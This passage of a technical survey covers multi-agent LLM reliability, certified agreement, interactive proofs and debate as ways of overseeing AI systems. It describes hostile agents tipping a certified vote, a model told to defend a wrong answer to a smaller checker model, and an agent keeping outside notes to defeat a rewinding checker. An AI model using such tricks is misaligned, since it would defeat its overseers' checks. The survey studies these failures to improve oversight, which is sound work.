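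Changing who communicated with whom, or for how long, did not remove this ceiling. Only mixing agents running on different models reduced the correlation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Pei, 2026) adds two further limits, the amount of text an agent can read and the information that messages lose. For a fixed budget, Pei's theory predicts when adding agents helps, when it stops helping and when it makes the result worse.

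### What a network cannot add to its evidence

Better discussion cannot make up for missing evidence. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) compares a network of agents that delegate work to each other with one ideal decision-maker who sees all the evidence the network has. Unless new information arrives from outside, the network cannot do better than the decision-maker, because the decision-maker could simulate the whole network and adopt its answer.

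If H is the available evidence, the ideal decision-maker chooses the action a that is most likely to be correct, and its probability of error is

V(H) = E[1 − max_a Pr(a is correct | H)].

A real network's error is V(H) + e(H), where e(H) ≥ 0 is the extra error from using the evidence badly. Discussion and review can reduce e(H), but reducing V(H) requires new evidence.

Ao and colleagues give the example of a service centre with twelve appointments and staff for eleven, so it needs one outside provider. A specialist who has read a provider list can send the coordinator only one yes-or-no report. The specialist could report whether provider 7 is available, and a yes would complete the plan. Or the specialist could report whether any provider is available. A yes is then more likely, but the coordinator would still have to look up the name, because no discussion of the report can reveal it.

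They also calculate how much a limited number of lookups can achieve. Suppose two providers must offer the same time slot, and the reports leave ten equally likely slots. If the providers do share a slot, a coordinator that can check three slots and then guess one more will find it at most 40 per cent of the time, because it can cover only four of the ten. Further reasoning cannot improve on this.

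Ao and colleagues also state that a coordinator can stop with a guaranteed correct plan only if one plan is correct in every situation that fits the evidence. The same condition applies to soundly certifying a claim, except that the coordinator does not need to know which of these situations it is in.

The comparison with an ideal decision-maker is a poor guide to whether a real team will beat a real model. For a mathematical question, the evidence already determines the answer, so an ideal decision-maker would never be wrong and V(H) would be zero. All of a real model's errors then count towards e(H), which voting and division of labour can reduce. MAKER succeeded in this way because each position in the puzzle determines the next move, so the model only had to work it out reliably. The bound is more useful for tasks such as planning or diagnosis, where the agents may lack a fact that would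 determine the answer.

### Certified agreement

A team may need a record that proves what its members agreed on, even if some members are hostile. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, describe a protocol for n agents of which at most f are hostile, with n at least 3f + 1. Each agent submits a verdict and its reasons, and the protocol then proceeds as follows:

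1. It selects the verdict with the most votes and stops without a result if fewer than 2f + 1 agents support it.
2. It checks whether at least 2f + 1 of these supporters gave similar reasons. To do this, a program turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. If enough reasons are similar, the record contains the verdict and a numerical summary of the reasoning.
3. If the reasons differ too much but the verdict leads by at least one vote, the record contains only the verdict. Otherwise, the protocol stops without a result.

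At least 2f + 1 agents sign each record. No more than f of them can be hostile, so at least f + 1 signers are honest.

| What a record might guarantee | When it does |
|---|---|
| Honest parties who compute the result get the same one | always, if the software gives identical results on every machine |
| At least f + 1 honest agents signed it | always |
| The summary is close to the reasons of the honest agents whose reasons went into it | when the record contains a summary |
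| The verdict is the one most honest agents gave | not guaranteed at the default settings |

Xu and colleagues found a record that met the first three guarantees but had the wrong verdict. Ten agents, two of them hostile, assessed a claim about climate change. Five of the honest agents found the evidence insufficient, and three thought it supported the claim. The hostile agents voted with the three, creating a five-to-five tie, which the protocol resolved in favour of "support". The five supporters had given similar reasons, and there were just enough of them to sign. The protocol therefore certified a verdict that most honest agents had rejected and that contradicted the benchmark's answer.

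Requiring a lead of at least one vote for every record prevents this attack. A verdict that leads by more than f votes is also the most common one among honest agents, because removing up to f hostile votes cannot erase that lead. Comparing the agents' reasons does not extend this guarantee to more verdicts. The group with similar reasons would need more than (n + f)/2 members, which leaves fewer than (n − f)/2 agents for any other verdict, so its verdict would already lead by more than f votes.

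Comparing reasons is also a poor filter. Honest agents who reached the same verdict often explained it in very different words, and about 90 per cent of the misleading explanations that Xu and colleagues designed to evade the filter were similar enough to pass.

Even the strongest guarantee concerns only what honest agents believe, and agents that share a misconception can sign a false verdict unanimously.

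### Acting only when past results justify it

Without a sound verifier, a team can use its past record to decide when an answer is reliable enough to use. The models' confidence can help, but how much depends on an agent's role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one agent argue for an essay's score, another criticize the argument, and a language model judge their reasoning. They tested how well the probabilities each agent assigned to its own words identified serious failures in its reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these probabilities scored 0.80 for the arguing agent and 0.63 for the critic.

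Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, use confidence only after comparing it with results on questions whose answers are known. In their experiments, three agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discussed multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system does the following:

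1. It averages the probabilities that the agents give to each answer. It records the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the next one.
2. It finds the k earlier questions whose figures at the same round were most similar, and calculates the share q̂ on which the leading answer was right.
3. It subtracts an allowance b for differences between those questions and the new one, and an allowance for chance. The result is a cautious estimate of the probability that the answer is right.
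4. If the estimate is at least 1 − α, the system gives the answer. Otherwise, it runs another round, and after the last round it passes the question to a person.

The cautious estimate is

L = q̂ − b − √(ln(Tm/δ) / 2k),

where T is the number of rounds and m is the number of values of k that the system tries. It uses the value of k that gives the highest L.

Under their assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of giving a wrong answer is at most

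β = δ + α + ε.

Here δ is the probability that the estimate is too high because of an unlucky sample of earlier questions. The term α is the risk that remains when the estimate is right, since an answer that is 90 per cent likely to be correct is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. The term ε allows for the loss from reducing a whole discussion to two numbers. Wang and colleagues set δ to 3 per cent and ε to 2 per cent, so the user's choice of β determines α.

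The method needs a lot of data because of the allowance for chance. With four rounds, three values of k and δ = 0.03, the allowance is 15 percentage points for 128 similar questions and 7.6 points for 512, the largest number that Wang and colleagues used. Even if the agents had answered all 512 correctly and b were zero, L could not exceed 92.4 per cent. Certifying 95 per cent reliability would require about 1,200 similar questions with no errors, and certifying 99 per cent would require about 30,000.

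The table gives results in per cent, with β as the error budget. Wrong answers are a share of all questions, including those the system did not answer.

| Benchmark | Error if the system always answers | Error budget | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24 | 31 | 27.9 | 3.2 | 88.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16 | 38 | 71.1 | 4.4 | 93.9 |
| ARC | 5 | 22 | 75.5 | 2.3 | 97.1 |
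| BIG-Bench Hard | 8 | 33 | 84.4 | 3.0 | 96.4 |
| MuSR | 34 | 76 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 70.3 |
| GPQA | 28 | 77 | 53.3 | 9.4 | 82.5 |

The system made few errors on the first four benchmarks, but the formal guarantee contributed little to this. On every benchmark, a system that answered every question would also have stayed within the error budget. The guarantee is even weaker for the answers the system gives. On LogiQA, it allows up to 39 per cent of them to be wrong, although only 11 per cent were.

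A simple confidence threshold can do about as well if it is tuned for each task. When Wang and colleagues adjusted two simpler methods to answer the same share of questions as their own method on the first four benchmarks, accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. They describe their method's advantage as procedural, because a user can state an error budget in advance and see which assumptions the result depends on.

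The most important assumption is that new questions come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark at random into earlier and new questions, so their experiments do not test what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose the agents were right on 97 per cent of earlier science questions when they were very confident, and users then start asking about a subject on which all three models share a misconception. The agents may be equally confident and produce the same two numbers, so the system will answer as readily as before. If these questions make up 10 per cent of the total and the agents confidently get 60 per cent of them wrong, these errors alone affect 6 per cent of all questions.

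Wang and colleagues show that the probability of b or ε being too small is added to β. They give no such correction for a change in the questions. The system cannot detect that change from the agents' confidence, so someone has to keep checking a sample of its new answers and recalibrate it when the error rate rises.

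## One prover answering a checker's random questions

Estimates based on past questions become unreliable when new questions are different. An *interactive proof* avoids this problem because its error rate depends only on the checker's random choices. The checker is trustworthy but has little computing power. It questions a powerful prover that may be lying, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced such proofs in 1985. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that the checker accepts a false claim with at most a small probability δ, whatever a dishonest prover does.

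The checker can reduce δ by repeating the proof with new random choices. If a false claim passes one run with probability at most 1/2, it passes all ten of ten independent runs with probability at most 1/1,024. The bound holds for every false claim, so a prover can't improve its chances by choosing an unfamiliar subject. A rejection doesn't show that the claim is false, because a prover can defend a true claim badly.

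### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

In 1977 Freivalds published a test that replaces most of the work of checking with random choices. Suppose a prover claims that the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, is a third matrix C. Computing the product directly takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications. The test works as follows:

1. The prover sends C.
2. The checker chooses a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
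3. The checker multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br). It also computes Cr.
4. It accepts if A(Br) = Cr.

A correct product always passes. As an example of an incorrect one, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's C has 51 as its last entry. If r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects. If r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the checker accepts the wrong product. The checker detects the error whenever the second entry of r is 1, which happens half the time.

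Any wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. With the other entries of r fixed, switching the k-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of (AB − C)r by a nonzero amount, so at least one of the two choices makes that entry nonzero and exposes the error. A wrong product passes twenty tests with probability at most 1/1,048,576.

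Each test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 6n² operations. For n = 1,000, twenty tests take about 120 million operations, compared with 2 billion for recomputing the product. Below 60 rows, twenty tests take more operations than recomputation. Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap, but all known methods still take work that grows faster than n². The checker can also save work by choosing each entry of r from a million values instead of two. At most one of the million can hide the error, so a single test is enough.

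As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a checker can apply the test to a finished result without any exchange with the prover. The test works because the prover must fix C before learning r. A prover that knew r in advance could change any entry in a column of C that r multiplies by 0, undetected.

### Sum-check, where the rounds matter

In other proofs, the checker has to ask its questions one at a time. In the sum-check protocol, for example, the checker verifies the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones. A polynomial with 30 variables has more than a billion such values, too many for a weak checker to add.

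A two-variable polynomial is enough to show the method. Let g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the correct sum is 6. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p.

1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) and claims that it equals g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed sum.
2. The checker sends a random number r₁ between 0 and p − 1. The prover must now defend the claim that g(r₁, 0) + g(r₁, 1) = s₁(r₁), which has one variable fewer.
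3. The prover sends s₂(Y) and claims that it equals g(r₁, Y). The checker confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = s₁(r₁) and picks another random number, r₂.
4. The checker computes g(r₁, r₂) itself and accepts if it equals s₂(r₂).

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 8. The correct s₁ is 4X + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add to 6, so the prover has to send another polynomial, such as 6X + 1. If r₁ is 5, the prover must then defend the value 31, although the correct one is 21. It sends 21Y + 5 instead of the correct 11Y + 5. If r₂ is 7, this polynomial gives 152, but g(5, 7) is 82, so the checker rejects.

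These lies would have succeeded only if r₁ or r₂ had been 0, where the false and correct polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. With m variables, a false sum therefore passes with probability at most md/p. For 30 variables, degree 3 and a prime p near a billion, this bound is less than one in ten million. The checker exchanges 30 short messages with the prover and evaluates the polynomial once.

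The checker must wait for each polynomial before it reveals the next random number, just as the nodes in the symmetry protocol had to wait for the prover's rearrangement. If the prover had known that r₁ would be 5, it could have sent a false polynomial with the correct value at 5. The remaining claim would then have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from that point on.

Shamir extended this technique in 1992 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a fast checker can verify answers by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a prover could convince a fast checker that the first player can always win a certain board game of limited length, even though a list of either player's possible strategies would be too long for the checker to read.

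However, the prover may need an enormous amount of time. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) gives proofs with a more practical prover for problems of size n that a computer can solve in T steps with moderate memory. If T grows no faster than n raised to a multiple of log n, the prover's time is polynomial in T and the checker's is polynomial in n.

### Why human judgement is an obstacle

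In the last step of the example, the checker computed g(5, 7), although the original sum involved only zeros and ones. This is easy when g is given by a formula. But suppose g indicates whether a person finds a passage of a contract acceptable, and its inputs are the binary digits of the passage's number. The person can judge every passage in the contract, but no passage corresponds to g(5, 7), because 5 and 7 are not binary digits.

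Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an *oracle*, or black box. The prover and the checker can ask it questions but can't see how it produces the answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE and related theorems can be false for computations that consult an oracle, citing 1994 papers by Chang and colleagues and by Fortnow. This is a serious problem for AI oversight, where the standard of correctness is often a person's judgement. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the classical methods would require something like the code behind that judgement, which nobody is likely to obtain.

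The argument from two worlds shows why, for some computations, a checker must ask the person about most of the input to be reliable. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is. In one world, every passage is acceptable. In the other, one randomly placed passage is not, and a dishonest prover sends the same messages an honest one would send in the first world. The checker can tell the worlds apart only by asking the person about the bad passage. If it asks about 100 passages, it finds the bad one 1 per cent of the time, and to find it two-thirds of the time, it must ask about two-thirds of the passages.

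### Proofs for computations that tolerate errors

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept this limit and look for computations that escape it. They want to use a single prover because debate assumes that two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which may not be realistic. Their main assumption is that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. Their simplest protocol for this case has four steps:

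1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the checker the top hash of a Merkle tree built from the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. It uses an existing cryptographic proof to show that the computation gives the claimed result if it receives the listed answers.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the checker puts the same questions to the oracle.
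4. The checker accepts if the cryptographic proof is valid and all the sampled answers match.

If the claimed result is wrong, robustness implies that more than a share ε of the listed answers are wrong. The checker's 2/ε random questions all miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14 per cent. With ε = 1 per cent, the checker asks 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. About 1,400 questions would reduce the chance of missing every wrong answer to one in a million.

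Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every judgement isn't very meaningful. But many important claims do depend on every judgement. For example, the claim that the contract above is acceptable is not robust, because one bad passage makes the contract unacceptable.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, may make many tasks robust. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows that this fails for the contract. If k people judge each of ℓ passages, changing about k/2 of the kℓ answers is enough to reverse the verdict on one passage and therefore on the whole contract. So ε must be below about 1/(2ℓ), however large k is, and the checker would need more than 4ℓ questions. Asking one person about every passage would take only ℓ questions.

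Claims about totals or averages are more likely to be robust. If 60 per cent of a million customer reviews are favourable, a few wrong judgements won't change the conclusion that most are. But the checker could establish this claim without a prover, by sampling reviews. A prover is more useful when getting the result from the judgements takes a long computation, such as fitting a statistical model to them.

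Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for computations that are not robust, provided that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The checker then needs to ask the oracle only one question, at a random point, because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at such a point. The sum-check protocol relies on the same fact. One can extend any database to such a polynomial, but the oracle must then answer at points that are not in the database, which a human judge can't do.

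Both approaches require the checker to have an exact description of what the prover is supposed to compute, though the checker lacks the time to compute it itself. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

### Rewinding the prover

A checker that controls the computer the prover runs on can also keep the prover from changing its answers by rewinding it. The checker saves the prover's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question. The prover doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its new answer to fit. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to design proofs for robust computations without cryptography.

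The prover works out all the oracle's answers and the steps of the computation, and encodes them in one long message that it doesn't send. To read a bit of the message, the checker returns the prover to its state just after it finished the message and asks for that bit. This lets the checker confirm that the steps are consistent, then compare a random sample of the answers with the oracle's.

The table compares the protocols. D is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in the computation, d is the number of stages in which questions to the oracle depend on earlier answers, S is the number of steps, and n is the input length. The figures for questions and rounds leave out constants and smaller factors.

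| Protocol | Assumption about the computation or oracle | Provers covered | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | Robust computation | All | d/ε | d × D |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | Robust computation | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1/ε | A fixed number |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | Low-degree oracle | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1 | log n |
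| Guan and colleagues | Robust computation | All that the checker can fully rewind | 1/ε | log S |

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations that consulted an image classifier between 256 and 67 million times. The classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The checker needed a median of about 76 queries to reduce the error probability to less than one in a trillion. By the sampling formula above, so few queries are enough only if the result stays correct when up to roughly 30 per cent of the answers are wrong. Running the computation was faster than checking the proof when the computation made fewer than about seven million queries, but for the largest computation, checking took an eighth of the time.

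The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the checker does not rewind. For instance, an AI agent that could write to an outside file might leave itself a note about the earlier questions.

### When a person does the checking

In all these proofs, the checker is a program that never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues instead consider a person who questions a language model and sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. Suppose that a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and that the person executes it correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every mistake lets the false claim pass, so the false-pass rate is at most

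q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by q̄ after every passed check. The person rejects as soon as a check fails, accepts if the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects if it hasn't reached 1/δ after a fixed number of rounds.

For a false claim, this value never grows on average, because it is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero. A quantity that can't be negative, starts at 1 and never grows on average has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. A checker that accepts only when the value reaches 20 therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 5 per cent, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions.

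A true claim must also pass every check. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, and the checker carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the claim passes K checks with probability at least (ac)^K. Suppose a person carries out each of twenty Freivalds tests correctly 99 per cent of the time and the model's answers are always adequate. A wrong product then passes with probability at most about 1.2 in a million, but the person may reject a correct product up to 18 per cent of the time.

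Some checks provide too little evidence to be practical. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as keeping a speaker's two sessions from overlapping. In each round, the organizer checks one requirement at random, which may catch a single conflict only 1 per cent of the time. If the organizer carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly, reaching an evidence value of 20 takes 332 passed checks, while checking all 100 requirements once without mistakes would show whether the schedule meets them. Freivalds' test avoids this problem by combining all the entries of the matrix, so even one wrong entry affects the result half the time.

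Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model, the prover, defended an answer and another, the checker, questioned it. The table shows how often the prover kept its initial answer and the checker accepted it. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains harder questions from many fields.

| Questions | Prover | Checker | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
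|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

On the harder exam, Haiku accepted false answers at least as often as true ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that Sonnet was right. In another test, on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6 per cent of runs, and in 9 per cent when they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the checker was a smaller model.

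The theorems do not apply to these simulations because the checking model challenged whatever seemed weakest instead of using prescribed checks with known false-pass rates. No people took part, so the values of a and c for human reviewers remain unknown. Anyone using the guarantee must justify a, c and q for their task. An average success rate isn't enough, because the prover may present its answers in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

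### Training the prover and the checker

Developers can train the checker to find useful questions instead of designing them by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) sets up a game between two neural networks. The prover gains when the checker accepts, whether or not the claim is true, and the checker loses when its verdict is wrong. The solutions of this game correspond to valid interactive proofs if the checker's loss is its error on the worst possible input and the prover responds as well as it can to the checker's strategy.

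In the first experiment, the networks had to determine whether two small graphs had the same structure. A checker that could question the prover learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly. One simple method is to pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the corresponding node in the other. A checker that received only a single message and could not reply did not improve, so the conversation was useful here, unlike in Freivalds' test.

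The second experiment used Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the checker. Hammond and Adam-Day trained both models for eight rounds on conversations in which the checker reached the right verdict. Questioning a prover improved the checker's accuracy by about 11 per cent over a checker trained alone. But part of this advantage may have come from the training method, which made the checker trained alone too reluctant to accept programs. A revised method greatly improved that checker's accuracy, but it helped some interactive protocols and harmed others.

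These checkers have no proven bound on their false-pass rate. The theorem concerns the worst possible input, but training used a finite set of examples and rewarded average performance. To estimate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day tested the checker ten times on each program and counted the programs it got wrong every time. Most of the protocols did better on this measure than a checker working alone, but a dishonest prover could still look for programs unlike any in the test set.

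## Two debaters before a limited judge

A checker that questions a single prover must find any flaw by itself. In the contract of 10,000 passages, it had to ask a person about most of them to find the one bad passage reliably. A second AI system that gains when the first one loses could point out the bad passage, so the person would need to read only that one. *Debate* builds on this idea by having two opposed AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who decides between them. Competition also makes it possible to check computations that consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. The classical theorems about single provers can fail for such computations.

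### Halving a disputed calculation

Suppose one AI system, the claimant, states the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps. Another, the challenger, says the result is wrong. The judge has time to check only one step.

1. The claimant states the value that the calculation had reached halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. The challenger chooses the half that it says contains an error.
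3. They repeat this with the chosen half until only one step remains, which takes 20 rounds.
4. The judge carries out that step. The claimant wins if the result matches its statement, and otherwise the challenger wins.

For example, a calculation that starts with 3 and doubles it eight times gives 768, but the claimant says 770.

| Round | Disputed stretch | Claimant's midpoint | Challenger's choice |
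|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start (3) to step 8 (770) | 48 after step 4 | second half |
| 2 | step 4 (48) to step 8 (770) | 192 after step 6 | second half |
| 3 | step 6 (192) to step 8 (770) | 385 after step 7 | first half |

The judge doubles 192, gets 384 instead of 385, and decides for the challenger.

A challenger that plays correctly can always defeat a false result. The disputed stretch starts with a correct value and ends with a wrong one. The challenger picks the first half if the claimant's midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right. Either way, the chosen half also starts with a correct value and ends with a wrong one, so repeated halving leaves a single wrong step for the judge to check. If the result is correct and the claimant gives only correct midpoints, the challenger can lead the judge only to correct steps.

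A judge who instead checked 1,000 random steps would have about a 0.1 per cent chance (1,000/1,048,576) of finding a single bad one. A debate over a billion steps would still take only 30 rounds. But the challenger must be able to do the calculation itself, because it has to know the right value at each midpoint. If it chooses the right half 99 per cent of the time, it makes all 20 choices correctly in only about 82 per cent of debates, and a claimant that exploits every mistake can win the rest with a false result.

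*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and both improve by playing against each other. In theory, if both play optimally, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. Without debate, the judge can settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. In the paper's first experiment, agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

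### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. It uses *cross-examination*, which replaces the repeated halving with a single exchange. The claimant writes down every intermediate value of the calculation, and the challenger names one that doesn't follow from the values before it. If the calculation consists of s two-input logical operations, the judge reads about log₂ s bits to learn which operation is in dispute, and three more for its two inputs and its output. For 2²⁰ operations, the judge reads about 23 bits, while the claimant's message has more than a million.

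No debate can do much better, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can read fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If there are fewer than n such positions, some input bit can never affect the verdict, even though it can change the right answer. With a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20.

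These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They also count only what the judge reads, not the work of writing the claimant's message and finding the error in it.

### What the debaters have to compute

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. The debaters argue about a computation of T steps, some of which require a person's judgement. An honest debater must be able to win with little more work than the computation takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The table shows their main results without constant factors. S is the memory the computation uses, and l is the length of a question to a person.

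| Form of debate | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | a fixed number |
| Cross-examination when people's answers vary | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Halving requires more work from the judge because each midpoint describes the computation's entire memory. In the first two rows, people always answer the same question the same way, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

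The last row covers the more realistic case in which people disagree. For every step that needs a judgement, the claimant estimates the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to pick the answer the computation continues with. The challenger can stop at any step and dispute the estimate. The judge then asks many people that one question and compares their answers with the claimant's estimate.

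Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions say to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The claimant leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If the challenger disputes the estimate, the claimant wins when the share of people who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. A correct claimant wins this kind of debate at least 60 per cent of the time, and an incorrect one at most 40 per cent. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap.

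K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's judgements. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most Kδ. For the contract, K is about 10,000. If each passage's chance of rejection rises from zero to 0.01 per cent, the chance that at least one is rejected rises to 63 per cent. K² is about 100 million, so having people read all 10,000 passages would take far less effort. Debate saves human effort on such a contract only if people's judgements are consistent.

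The fixed number of judgements can be very large even when K is small. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter analysis might lower this number, and the version of the theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how the number of judgements grows than about how many a debate would need.

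The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the debaters. They must predict people's answers very accurately on any question that may come up, and be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check given enough time. The theorem defines correctness by people's judgements, so an error that most people share counts as correct.

People answer the judge's questions only while developers train the debaters. Once the system is in use, users trust the claimant's output as long as the challenger raises no objection. A certificate then means only that a trained challenger found nothing to object to.

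### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step of a long argument takes a lot of work. In *recursive debate*, the claimant instead splits its claim into a few subclaims, the challenger picks one to dispute, and the claimant splits that one in turn. The debaters write out only the part of the argument they disagree about.

The claimant can abuse its freedom to choose the subclaims. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and the claimant says that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. When the challenger picks an interval, the claimant divides it into ten more. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten subclaims is false. The challenger would have to factor x to find out which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do so. It can therefore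 only guess, and a wrong guess leads the judge to an interval that contains no factor.

Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose unprompted in experiments. It doesn't affect the halving example, because a fixed calculation determines every midpoint and the challenger can work them out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the challenger's task so that it no longer has to find the flaw. The claimant becomes a *prover* and the challenger an *estimator*:

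1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for their answers.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

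In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its previous probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the new probabilities.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims that must all be true for the original claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator judges the original claim false and gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and argues that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about which subclaims are true.

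Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy of the prover, some estimator that uses moderately more computing power can hold the prover's average payoff to at most

Pr(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where d is the depth of the debate, η is a small error term, and ρ measures how fragile the arguments are. An honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims and uses arguments that meet the limit ρ can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. A prover that is right on 60 per cent of questions can thus earn little more than 60 per cent of that amount. Developers could tell from the payoff whether training had produced a truthful prover.

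### The stability assumption

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim is that most do. Errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies to reverse this conclusion, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. If a conclusion instead requires all q subclaims to be correct, a single error overturns it and ρ is q.

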